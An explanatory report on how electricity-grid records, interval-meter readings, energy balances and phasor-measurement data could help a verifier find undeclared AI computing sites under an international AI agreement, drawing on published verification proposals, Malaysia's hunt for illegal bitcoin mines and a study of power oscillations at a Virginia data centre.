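# Sharing electricity-grid data to verify international AI agreements

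## Why electricity records could help verify an AI agreement

Sharing electricity-grid data is one possible way to check whether states comply with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Each member state would give records of the electricity flowing through its territory to a verifier, the international body that judges compliance. The verifier would search those records for undeclared sites, which are computing facilities that the agreement covers but the state has not reported. The idea depends on AI's heavy use of electricity. Developers build large AI systems through training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips work on one calculation for weeks or months, and the largest sites draw as much electricity as a small city.

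No published account describes a working arrangement for sharing electricity-grid data to verify an AI agreement. The available information comes from power-grid engineering, data sharing that states already practise in other fields, and a handful of proposals for verifying AI agreements.

### The verification task

Most of these proposals limit computing, because inspectors can count chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, includes a full draft treaty. Members could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a chip performs, and would need approval and monitoring for runs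 between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Within 120 days, they would also have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

Under a rule like this, the verifier has to monitor the sites it knows about and search for the ones it doesn't. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, make a similar distinction between unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add a third task, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site. They expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first of the three to become unworkable as agreements cover smaller clusters. They also think verification depends on this search, since a verifier that cannot find hidden sites monitors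 only the computing that states choose to show it. If the verifier can track every new chip, it needs to search for hidden sites only once, at the start of the agreement. Grid records from the months before and after that date would then be the most valuable.

Electricity records could help a verifier find AI chips whose owners are unknown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends putting most of the effort into tracking the chips themselves, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones and a verifier could watch them all. But watching factories works better for chips not yet made than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that counts AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think owners could be found for much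 of the remainder, which would still leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips would have to draw power to be of any use, and a million H100s running at once would need more than 1,000 megawatts.

### Power, energy and who measures them

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) for large sites. Energy is the total used over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 10 MW uses 240 MWh in a day. An interval meter records the energy used in each short period, typically 15 to 60 minutes. Dividing that energy by the length of the period gives the average power, so 2.5 MWh in 15 minutes means an average draw of 10 MW.

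Power stations feed the transmission grid, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. Substations lower the voltage and pass the power to distribution networks, which serve homes and most businesses. Very large users often connect directly to the transmission grid. A facility's point of interconnection is where its own wiring meets the public grid. Electricity is measured at nearly every handover, either for billing or to keep the system stable.

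| Stage | Who usually holds the records | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | Plant owner and transmission operator | Output, planned and actual |
| Transmission grid | Transmission operator, the company or agency that runs the high-voltage lines | Control-room telemetry (SCADA), usually one reading every one to several seconds; at some points, phasor measurements, typically 30 or 60 a second |
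| Distribution network | Distribution company | Substation readings and a map of connections |
| Customer | Distribution company or electricity supplier | Interval-meter readings and bills |
| New connections | Grid companies, sometimes a regulator | Applications, and in some places a register of large loads with location and size |

A government that agreed to share grid data would have to collect it from several organisations, some of them private companies. These records do not include power that a site generates for its own use, known as behind-the-meter generation.

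### From chips to megawatts

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 10 MW for 10,000, which scales up to 100 MW for 100,000. These figures work out to 1.3 kilowatts (kW) and 1.0 kW per chip, although both pairs of researchers cite the same Nvidia datasheet.

The chip alone accounts for only 0.7 kW. Nvidia sells H100s in an eight-chip server, the DGX H100, and rates the whole server, including its ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, at a maximum of 10.2 kW. That is 1.275 kW per chip, or 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips, which Scher and Thiergart evidently rounded up. Koopmanschap and Barten appear to have rounded the same calculation to a power of ten, which matters little in a paper that compares sites of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

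Neither estimate includes the power for cooling outside the servers or the losses in the site's electrical equipment, which the grid must also supply. Assuming these add a typical 20%, the 100,000 chips need about 153 MW at the point of interconnection. But servers seldom run at their rated maximum for long, so the site may draw less. Someone who knew only the number of H100s in the building could reasonably expect it to draw anywhere from 100 to 150 MW.

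The amount of computing a given electricity load can support depends on the age of the chips. Nvidia's DGX B200, an eight-chip server that reached customers in 2025, has a rated maximum of about 14.3 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip. Nvidia lists each chip as about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers now use for much of their training. At that speed, roughly 44,000 of the newer chips match 100,000 H100s, and they draw up to about 80 MW, excluding cooling.

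Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt rises about 1.6 times a year. The DGX B200 improved on the DGX H100 by that factor over roughly two years, which is slower than the trend. If the trend held, computing that takes 130 MW on H100s would take about 50 MW after two years and 32 MW after three. A treaty that set its reporting threshold in megawatts would let more computing go unreported each year unless the parties kept lowering the threshold.

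The same figures can be used to estimate the energy a forbidden training run would use. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, in which case 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days and 100 H100s take 117 days. At 1.3 kW per chip, each run uses around 360 MWh, but the large cluster draws 13 MW for a little over a day and the small one draws 0.13 MW for almost four months. Going by Scher and Thiergart's comparison of 6 MW with about 5,500 US homes, 360 MWh is what about 40 homes use in a year. That is too little to notice in a regional total, so annual energy statistics would not help. A verifier would need records for individual sites and would look in them for high power.

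### Power data in the published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that five include power monitoring. Those five differ considerably in what the monitoring is expected to do and where the data would come from.

Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among "national technical means", methods a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. They distinguish passive monitoring, in which a state obtains grid data by espionage, from active monitoring, in which it measures activity on the grid with its own devices. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and concluded that the growth figures might be too high. The comparison shows that electricity can serve as a check on official claims, but the economists used national totals, which are too coarse to reveal a single building.

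Wasil and colleagues also suggest converting the energy that reaches a data centre into an approximate number of FLOP. But 360 MWh powers about 1.6 times as much computing on a DGX B200 as on a DGX H100, and a meter at the site boundary can't show which one is inside. The total also doesn't distinguish training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. They accept that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

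Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity use is a good way to find hidden sites, because a state could use distributed training, in which several distant sites share one run. It could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, which they consider too small a footprint to help much with detection. They argue that a government set on cheating could afford this even if it made the run 30 per cent more expensive.

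A year later, Scher and colleagues rated power monitoring more highly, calling it very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, but they gave it no credit for smaller clusters. Aaron Scher is the lead author of both documents, and the change seems to reflect a different target more than a different opinion, since the draft treaty starts with the biggest sites and works down. This leaves a wide gap in coverage, because by the treaty's arithmetic, 1,000 H100s drawing little more than 1 MW would reach the prohibited level of training in under 12 days. For clusters of that size, the draft relies on sales records, whistleblowers and inspections.

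Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to visit any site with anomalous power use, for example to check that aluminium smelters have not been secretly converted into data centres. They describe electricity data as less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share, though they give this claim only one sentence.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contains the proposal closest to sharing grid data. If states must declare their data centres, power-system data can expose omissions, even though a site's overall power draw reveals very little about the computing inside. Unlike Scher and colleagues, Harack and colleagues regard the layout of a grid as strategically valuable in its own right, and they look for a way to compare information without disclosing it. The state would enter its account of the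 grid into a secure computer system that both sides trust, the verifier would enter its own estimates, and the system would return only the answers to agreed questions.

Harack and colleagues point out that a verifier using this scheme might choose inputs whose answers reveal more than the state intended, and that the state might work out from the questions how much foreign intelligence services already know. They present the scheme as promising but unfinished.

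### What counts as sharing

A verifier can get power data in three ways, which the proposals do not always distinguish. A state can hand over its records, an intelligence service can obtain them or take its own measurements without the state's agreement, or inspectors can install meters inside a declared data centre. Only the first is data sharing in the sense meant here, and each of the three has its own weakness.

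Meters that inspectors install give the most trustworthy readings, since the verifier controls the instrument. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call power accounting, in which inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw, compare that with the site's actual draw, and treat an excess as a sign of undeclared chips. The method is harder to apply where old and new chips, or AI and ordinary computers, share a building. Power readings can also confirm that a facility has shut down as promised, provided the verifier knows about any generators on the site. But inspectors can install meters only in buildings they already know about, so meters cannot lead them to an undeclared site.

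Intelligence gathering reaches undeclared sites, and the suspected state has less chance to alter the evidence. But that evidence is likely to be incomplete, and the intelligence service that holds it may not want to share it.

Electricity records that a state hands over could cover the whole country and go back years, and the verifier could discuss them openly with the people who produced them. They could also help identify data centres that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above may still have an unusual power draw. The drawback is that the records come from the state under suspicion.

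### The argument for sharing

The case for asking states to share grid data rests on four premises.

1. A site that the agreement covers draws its power through a grid that somebody measures.
2. The records of that grid separate AI computing from other uses of electricity.
3. States could lawfully hand the records over, and would be willing to.
4. The verifier could tell a true record from a false one.

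Using electricity records for verification depends on data centres having a measured supply, but the method can still work at other sites if one lacks it. Scher and Thiergart argue that a capable state could run a hidden cluster with no grid connection, citing the US Navy's 100 or more reactors, which have electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Wasil and colleagues raise the possibility of a data centre inside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to hide computing at any scale. A state that generated its own power could keep the site out of grid records, but it would have to build and fuel a power plant, which satellites might detect.

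The verifier would use electricity records to decide where to look and rely on inspections for proof, so the records don't have to separate AI from other loads perfectly. How good the separation must be depends on how many inspections the verifier can make. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. These are visits to a suspected site at another member's request, and each needs the consensus of the treaty's governing council. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably an undercount, and it doesn't include factories with a similarly steady draw. If the records only picked out large, constant loads, the verifier could use up a year's inspections in a big country on legitimate businesses.

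Researchers have paid the least attention to the legality of sharing electricity records and the willingness to do so. The version of energy monitoring that Wasil and colleagues describe needs neither because it assumes no cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring requires help from electricity companies, but they leave legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis. That leaves a one-sentence reassurance from Scher and colleagues and an opposing concern from Harack and colleagues, neither supported by evidence of what states have agreed to share before.

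Doubt about whether the records are true is the most damaging kind, because it applies to every site in the country at once. A government able to build a secret data centre will usually have some authority over the companies that keep the meter readings. The verifier would therefore need to check the records against a source the government does not control, such as the independent estimates in Harack and colleagues' scheme. Accepting a doctored record would be worse than having no record, because it would give the verifier a reason to stop looking.

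## What interval meters can show

Electricity companies already collect interval-meter readings for billing, so a verifier could request existing records. It could search individual meters for the steady, heavy use typical of large computing sites, and it could compare the electricity entering an area with the total that customers' meters record.

### Meters in homes, at large sites and in substations

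A smart meter is an interval meter that also reports its readings remotely. In Malaysia, household smart meters send their readings by radio to the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), which uses them to bill customers and detect tampering, according to a TNB spokesman.

Factories, hospitals and data centres have larger revenue meters, also used for billing. In Britain, these meters take half-hourly readings of active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which only sustains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. *Data Centre Utilisation*, a dataset from UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the south-east and east of England, combines the readings with the maximum power each site has contracted to draw. Some data centres have several meters, and the company adds their readings together. A verifier would have to do the same, since a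 10 MW site with four meters could otherwise look like four 2.5 MW customers.

Bulk meters measure the electricity passing through a substation that serves many customers. In Britain, grid supply points are the substations where the transmission grid feeds a distribution network. Open Net Zero, a public catalogue of energy data, lists half-hourly voltage, current and power readings for a sample of them. UK Power Networks' *Grid Supply Points Overview* draws on data that the company exchanges with the national system operator. Both organisations therefore hold information about the same substations, which a verifier could compare.

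The verifier would have little use for household readings. A typical British home connection can deliver about 23 kW, enough for 18 H100s, so nobody could run a large cluster from one. Ignoring homes would also avoid most of the privacy problem. Britain's average demand is about 30,000 MW, so at most 3,000 customers could average 10 MW, and the actual number must be far lower because homes and small businesses use much of the supply. The few thousand largest meters would cover every grid-connected site of that size and many smaller ones.

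The amount of data would also be manageable. A half-hourly meter produces 17,520 readings a year, so 3,000 meters produce about 53 million. Malaysia's 5.56 million smart meters would produce 97 billion at the same rate.

Some transmission operators already track their largest customers individually. ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, had approved 7,502 MW of large loads to switch on by August 2025. The sites' individual peaks that month added up to 3,694 MW, about half the approved capacity, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview August 2025* (2025). A verifier would therefore learn more from the meters than from the approvals.

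### The shape of a computing load

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the pattern to look for as a high, continuous load that stays nearly flat day and night. One way to measure flatness is the load factor, a site's average power divided by its peak. A shopping centre that draws 10 MW for 12 hours and 2 MW for the other 12 has a load factor of 0.6. A computing site that averages 9.5 MW and peaks at 10 MW has a load factor of 0.95.

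Not all data centres have a flat load. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit for grid engineers, describe ERCOT's analysis of cloud data centres in Texas. Sites that mainly store data had a steady load, but the load at sites that mainly compute rose and fell with demand on the whole grid. A search for perfectly flat loads would miss some ordinary data centres and could miss AI sites that serve the public, because their work depends on when people use them.

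The power demand of AI training also fluctuates. According to Meier and colleagues, training sites have a baseline of about 60 to 70 per cent of peak demand, with bursts to full load. All the machines in a training run depend on one another, so one failure stops the run and can cut the active load by 30 to 50 per cent. These stops and restarts can happen tens of times a day.

Interval meters smooth out most of these changes, so a busy training site appears in the data as a flat load with some irregular dips. If a 10 MW site loses 4 MW for three minutes, the average for that half-hour falls by only 0.4 MW, or 4 per cent. Twenty such failures a day would leave small dips in at most 20 of the 48 readings. The rise and fall within each training step takes seconds and would not show up at all, which is why faster instruments are of interest.

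Many other users have a similar profile. Aluminium smelters and chip plants run around the clock because stopping is expensive. Cold stores also run constantly, though they use more power in warm weather. Hospitals use a lot of power at night and more by day. Cryptocurrency mines, which run specialised computers to earn digital currency, are probably the closest match. Meier and colleagues describe the mines' load as stable unless high electricity prices lead the owners to cut back, so a verifier could check whether a site's use falls when prices jump. But a mine with a fixed-price contract would have less reason to react, and an AI site could imitate the response.

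UK Power Networks has built standard half-hourly profiles from the readings of connected customers, and Open Net Zero lists them. They cover homes, commercial and industrial users, electric-vehicle charging, railways and data centres. A verifier could compare each large meter with these profiles to find those that resemble data centres. However, the profiles group all industry together, so they would not help much in telling a data centre from a smelter or a chip plant.

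UK Power Networks has also published readings from individual data centres, without their names, in *Data Centre Demand Profiles*. It used addresses and other public sources to work out whether each site was company-owned or shared by several tenants. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, analysed the readings from January 2023 to April 2026, which covered 96 data centres. It had separately found 80 in the same region using building energy certificates. The totals differ even though nobody in the UK was trying to hide these buildings. The sources may define a site differently, and UK Power Networks' data include 24 low-voltage sites that are probably small.

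### How the search weakens as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten analysed how well power monitoring would work for facilities of three sizes. Their counts of data centres come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Facility | Continuous draw | Data centres worldwide above this size | Other users with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip plants, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and universities |
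| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

The ranges for 10 MW and 100 kW come from Pilz and Heim, who gave the 10 MW range as a 70 per cent confidence interval. Scher and Thiergart take a single figure of about 500 from the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten had no estimate for 1 MW, so they used the counts at 100 kW and 10 MW as limits. The true number could be anywhere between these limits, and the upper one is more than 20 times the lower.

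Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an electricity company would see the load of a 10 MW AI site but couldn't tell from its size that it was used for AI. They note that the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 1 MW site can't be told apart from hospitals and hotels, and at 100 kW they find no distinguishing power signature.

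They rate power monitoring effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents, partly effective at 10,000 and 1,000, and ineffective at 100. If the state actively conceals the site, for example by generating its power off the grid, they rate the method partly effective at 100,000 and ineffective at every smaller size.

Koopmanschap and Barten see power data mainly as a complement to satellite and aerial images. Their figures suggest that a verifier with a meter reading, an address and a satellite image could eliminate most hospitals, hotels and supermarkets by dividing power by floor area. They note that a 10,000-chip facility fits in about 2,000 square metres, which works out to 5,000 watts per square metre at 10 MW. Hospitals typically average less than 50, so one that drew 10 MW would need at least 200,000 square metres. Dividing by floor area would not rule out cryptocurrency mines, which pack machines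 almost as tightly, or some heavy industry.

### The energy balance

An undeclared site might take power without passing it through a customer meter. The verifier could look for such a site with an energy balance, which compares the electricity entering an area with everything that should account for it:

unexplained power = supply into the area − metered use − expected losses

The expected losses are mostly technical losses, the energy that wires and transformers turn into heat. Any loss beyond the expected amount is non-technical loss, which includes theft, faulty meters and customers missing from the billing system. *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) describes a two-step search for theft. The operator first checks whether the supply into a residential area exceeds the sum of its customers' readings, the technical loss and an allowance for error.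 It looks at individual customers only if it does.

For example, suppose 400 MW enters an area, customers' meters record 380 MW, and engineers expect to lose 12 MW. This leaves 8 MW unexplained, enough to run about 5,000 H100s with cooling. How suspicious this gap is depends on the errors in the total meter reading and the loss estimate. If these errors are independent, with standard deviations of about 2 MW and 3 MW, their combined standard deviation is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 MW, and the gap is about 2.2 times that.

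Assuming normally distributed errors, an honestly reported area would show a gap that large about 1.3 per cent of the time. A verifier checking 500 such areas would expect six or seven false alarms. More readings would reduce the random part of the meter error, but engineers who underestimate an area's losses will probably do so every month. Even with no meter error, the gap would be only 2.7 standard deviations.

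Comparing an area with its own past would work better. A constant error in the loss estimate affects last year's and this year's balances equally, so it cancels out when the verifier subtracts one from the other. An area that had no gap for years and then developed one of 8 MW would deserve attention, particularly if the gap was the same day and night.

The size of the area matters even more. If errors grow in proportion to supply, an area receiving 4,000 MW has a combined error of 36 MW, so an 8 MW gap would go unnoticed. An area receiving 40 MW has an error of about 0.4 MW, so the same gap would be more than 20 standard deviations. The verifier therefore needs readings from small substations, which some countries don't meter.

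The method also works less well on grids in poorer countries. Bariya and Flaspohler (2025), in *Estimating Technical Loss without Power Flows*, cite network losses of around 5 per cent in higher-income countries and regularly well over 20 per cent elsewhere. They say the sensors normally used to estimate these losses are almost absent from distribution grids in low- and middle-income countries, and propose using voltage readings from scattered points instead. If the area in the example lost 20 per cent of its supply, and engineers could estimate that loss to within a quarter, the error would be about 20 MW, which is more than enough to hide an 8 MW site.

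Even when engineers can estimate technical losses well, ordinary theft and faulty meters leave some electricity use unexplained. In Greece, non-technical losses were up to 4.5 per cent of electricity consumption between 2019 and 2023, according to *Transformer autoencoder with local attention for sparse and irregular time series* (2026). Greece uses roughly 50 million MWh a year, so losses at that rate average about 250 MW. Most of this is probably spread thinly over many customers, but a hidden 10 MW site would add little to the national figure. The paper's records, which came from the Greek distribution operator, had gaps and irregular readings because data was collected inconsistently. A verifier should expect similar problems in records from honest states.

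*Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (2020) combined the balance with individual customers' readings by adding each area's non-technical loss, along with the local temperature, to customers' usage records. On real data, this method scored at least 3 per cent higher than the alternatives on F0.5, a measure that penalises false accusations more than missed thieves. That weighting would suit a verifier that can make only a few inspections, though the improvement is small.

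The energy balance cannot detect a site that has a working meter and a false description. If the 8 MW site had registered as a cold store and paid its bills, its use would be part of the 380 MW, and the balance would be zero. The verifier would then have to rely on the shape of the load, the floor area and other evidence of what happens there.

### Malaysia's search for illegal mines

Malaysia has conducted one of the largest searches for hidden computing, in this case bitcoin mining. The energy ministry told parliament that investigators had found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, which cost the utility TNB RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion), according to Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025).

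Miners commonly bypass the meter. A court in Ipoh fined one who did so RM20,000 in October 2022, according to the Energy Commission's *Individual Found Guilty of Electricity Theft for Bitcoin Mining Activities Fined RM20,000.00* (2022). In a pilot project described in The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025), TNB put meters on distribution transformers, which supply a neighbourhood or a group of businesses, to find areas that received more electricity than customers had paid for. It also keeps a database of owners and tenants suspected of stealing power for mining, to plan inspections. Investigators use drones and handheld thermal devices to look for excess heat, and TNB carries out raids with the police and other agencies.

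The government credits the meters with much of the progress. Between 2021 and 2025, TNB found 5,133 theft cases among customers with smart meters, with the annual count rising from 379 to 1,900, according to Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026). The deputy prime minister attributed the increase to better detection, but more theft or more smart meters would also raise the count. These cases cost TNB RM41 million, less than 1 per cent of its mining losses, so smart meters alone don't explain how it found the mines. The ministry did not say in its reply to parliament how many premises each method uncovered.

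The mines were small. The average loss was about RM330,000 per site, enough to pay for a steady 75 kW load for a year at an assumed tariff of RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour. Raid figures suggest a similar size. ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), a secondary source citing the deputy home minister, reports 75,578 machines seized in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026. That is about 25 machines per raid, which would draw roughly 80 kW at a typical 3.3 kW each.

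This is close to the 100 kW at which Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinguishing power signature, yet TNB found thousands of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten considered the size and shape of a load, whereas many of TNB's targets were stealing electricity. If a transformer supplies 500 kW and 75 kW of that is missing from customers' meters, the gap is 15 per cent, which is hard to explain as ordinary losses. The theft continues, and in May 2026 the deputy energy minister put the annual loss at RM700 million, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). At the same assumed tariff, that is equivalent to a continuous load of 160 MW, about as much as a single site with 100,000 H100s.

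A state-backed site would be harder to find than these mines. The state could give it a proper connection and pay the bill, so there would be no unbilled power to detect. TNB was losing money and wanted to find the mines, but a utility under government orders might help to hide an undeclared site. The Malaysian authorities made nearly 700 raids a year and could tolerate frequent mistakes, whereas a verifier would have only the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections. A large site's power use would make the verifier's job easier, however. A site with 10,000 H100s draws more than 100 times as much power as the average mine TNB found, so if the readings were not falsified, it would appear among the country's largest customers, however the state had described it.

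## What phasor measurements can show

Phasor measurement units (PMUs), which transmission operators install to monitor the stability of the high-voltage grid, are fast enough to record changes in power that interval meters average out. If training leaves a recognisable rhythm in a site's power use, a verifier could use PMU records to distinguish training sites from other large users with similar meter readings.

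### How a PMU works

The voltage on a grid is a wave that repeats 60 times a second in North America and 50 times a second in most other places. Engineers write it as

x(t) = √2 · X · cos(2πft + φ)

where f is the grid's frequency, X is the size of the wave (its root-mean-square value) and φ is its angle, meaning its position in the cycle relative to a reference wave. A phasor is the pair X and φ. It condenses a stretch of waveform into two numbers, and the current has a phasor too.

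A phasor measurement unit (PMU) samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, estimates the phasors from a short window of samples, and sends them out with the time of measurement. The time comes from navigation satellites, so PMUs hundreds of kilometres apart share one reference wave and operators can compare their angles. The clock must be very accurate because a 60 Hz wave goes through 360 degrees in 16.7 milliseconds, so an error of one millisecond shifts the angle by almost 22 degrees. Tampering with the clock signal would therefore corrupt the record.

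Clock errors affect power readings less than phase angle readings. The active power in each phase is the voltage magnitude times the current magnitude times the cosine of the angle between them, and a clock error shifts the voltage and current angles equally. A verifier interested mainly in one site's power could still use the readings if it doubted the clock.

At 30 reports a second, a PMU produces 54,000 reports every half-hour, while a British meter records one reading. For 3,000 large customers, a year of PMU data would come to about 2.8 trillion reports for each quantity measured, compared with 53 million half-hourly meter readings. A verifier would probably have to use the meter readings to narrow the list of sites, then ask for PMU data site by site.

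### Why training makes power rise and fall

In each of a training run's many steps, every chip processes its share of the data, then the chips exchange results and wait for one another before starting the next step. Power use is high during computing and low during memory transfers, communication and waiting, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. This cycle in the chips' power use typically repeats once every 1 to 10 seconds (0.1 to 1 Hz). Variation within the computing phase adds faster fluctuations, which can reach 5 to 59 Hz.

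The changes in the chips' power add up because the chips all switch between computing and communicating at the same time. Suppose each of 10,000 chips draws 0.4 kW less while it communicates. If they all communicate at once, the site's power drops by 4 MW. If they communicated at independent times, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by around 40 kW, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of their number. Ordinary data centres run many unrelated tasks, so their load is much smoother.

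Some sites do show this effect. Chatterjee and colleagues reproduce a load profile from an operating AI data centre with both slow and fast cycles, and they note that American Electric Power, a large US utility, has reported similar ones. A verifier needs to know how stable and distinctive the cycle is, which requires a long record from one site. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review by an independent researcher that has not yet been peer reviewed, lists 19 field records of large computing loads, only one of which follows the rhythm of a single site for about a year.

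### A 100 MW data centre in Virginia

That record comes from Dominion Energy, the main electricity company in Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (2026), investigated power swings that had worried Dominion's operators in July 2025. One line was out of service, which left a group of substations with a single supply line. The power on that line swung by 10 to 15 MW, and the control room received alarms that the line had reached 90 per cent of its limit. The alarms were intermittent because the SCADA readings were too slow to catch every peak.

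The operators suspected instability, in which equipment that works well on a strong grid starts to oscillate when the grid around it weakens. This was reasonable because the swings appeared right after the outage, and Dominion had already seen controllers perform poorly on weakened parts of its network.

Mishra and colleagues used PMU data from four substations, at 30 reports a second. They first split the power record into its component frequencies and compared the periods before and after the outage. After the outage, there was a strong new oscillation at 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. It also had components at multiples of that frequency, which means it was not a smooth wave. The oscillation was almost entirely in active power, whereas many of those Dominion had seen before involved voltage and reactive power.

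To find the source of the oscillation, researchers calculated how strongly each line took part in it at 0.40, 0.80 and 1.20 Hz. One substation, labelled H, serves a 100 MW data centre through two connections, Load 1 and Load 2, which normally share the site's power equally. Load 2 took part strongly and Load 1 not at all. Older records explained the difference by showing that Load 1's power had temporarily moved to Load 2 that month.

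A line can show a strong rhythm that started elsewhere. The line supplying that part of the network swung almost as much as Load 2 because the same power flowed through both. Mishra and colleagues therefore treated power as the cause and voltage as the effect, and measured how closely the two moved together at each frequency and with what delay. For Load 2, the relationship was what they would expect of a source. They used only the size of the voltage because errors in the PMUs' internal clocks had contaminated the angle data.

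Data from the 24 hours around the outage, which happened at about 18:05, showed similar rhythms earlier in the day. The data centre's own pattern did not change when the line went out. Its cycling had happened to pause just before the outage, so the rhythm looked new when the minutes before and after were compared. The outage had only pushed all of the data centre's power onto one line, which made the swing obvious.

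Finally, they looked at the whole period since Load 2 began operating in June 2024. Three main rhythms appeared over about a year:

| Frequency | Time per cycle | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 Hz | 1.4 seconds | Mid-June to early September 2024, and never again |
| 0.4 Hz | 2.5 seconds | Nearly a year after the site began operating |
| 0.2 Hz | 5 seconds | The most common rhythm; its frequency drifted in December 2024 and held steady in 2025 |

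Each pattern lasted at least several days. Mishra and colleagues could not say whether the drifting and steady versions of the 0.2 Hz rhythm had the same cause.

They also never identify what the data centre was computing. They call the rhythm a "load duty cycle" and discuss AI training only as general background. All three frequencies fall in the range that Chatterjee and colleagues give for training steps, which suggests training. But the swing was 10 to 15 per cent of the site's rating, well below the 30 to 40 per cent implied by Meier and colleagues' description of training sites. A site that mixed training with other work, or smoothed its load with batteries, could produce a swing of that size. Cheerla goes further than Dominion's evidence when he describes the 0.40 Hz rhythm as workload cycling.

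### Where the sensors would have to be

The swing was easy to see on the one line that carried all the data centre's power, but it faded quickly upstream. At the next substation, it spread over two transformers and three more lines. An even split would have put 2 to 3 MW on each of those five paths. The nearest power station, a 700 MW plant with four identical units, showed no measurable response.

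A site with a 10 MW load and the same proportional swing would vary by 1 to 1.5 MW at its own connection. Split across five paths, that swing would be 0.2 to 0.3 MW on each, on lines that may carry hundreds of megawatts. Analysts can extract a weak oscillation from a noisy record if it stays constant for long enough, and days of steady cycling would help. They would still struggle to trace it to one building if several data centres shared the upstream substation.

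The verifier would therefore need a PMU at the substation that serves the site, ideally with separate readings for each of the site's connections. If Dominion had measured only Load 1, its July 2025 data would have shown no rhythm at the data centre. Readings from further upstream can also mislead, because a rhythm can grow stronger on a line when the operator reroutes power, even if nothing changes at the facility. A verifier that mistook the outage for the start of a training run would have misdated the start by at least several hours.

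This fading has one exception. Large grids have natural frequencies, mostly between 0.1 and 2 Hz, at which generators in different regions swing against one another. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that a load cycling near one of these frequencies could amplify the swing and spread it over long distances. Distant PMUs might then detect a site they would otherwise miss, but only if its load happened to cycle near one of these frequencies, which a verifier could not arrange.

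Grid operators have their own reasons to measure these loads closely. American Transmission Company, which runs lines in and around Wisconsin, limits oscillations above 0.1 Hz to 25 MW peak to peak. ERCOT has proposed that large loads should not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds, a limit that the swings at Dominion's site would have reached or exceeded. Enforcing these limits requires fast instruments at the point of interconnection, where a verifier would also want them. The limits also give the owners of legitimate sites a reason to smooth their load, so a missing rhythm will become weaker evidence that a site isn't training.

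### The problem with a training signature

Training does not always produce the same rhythm, so a verifier cannot rely on automatically searching every large site's data for a single pattern. Dominion's site produced three main rhythms in a year, and a search tuned to the summer of 2024 would have missed everything after early September. Mishra and colleagues conclude that these changes make even "normal behaviour" hard to define for a single data centre.

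The training process itself need not produce a fixed frequency. The length of a step depends on model size, the amount of data per step, the number of chips and the speed of the network between them, all of which developers change from one run to the next. A search would have to look for any sustained cycle between roughly 0.1 and 1 Hz, which is a much looser test than looking for one known frequency.

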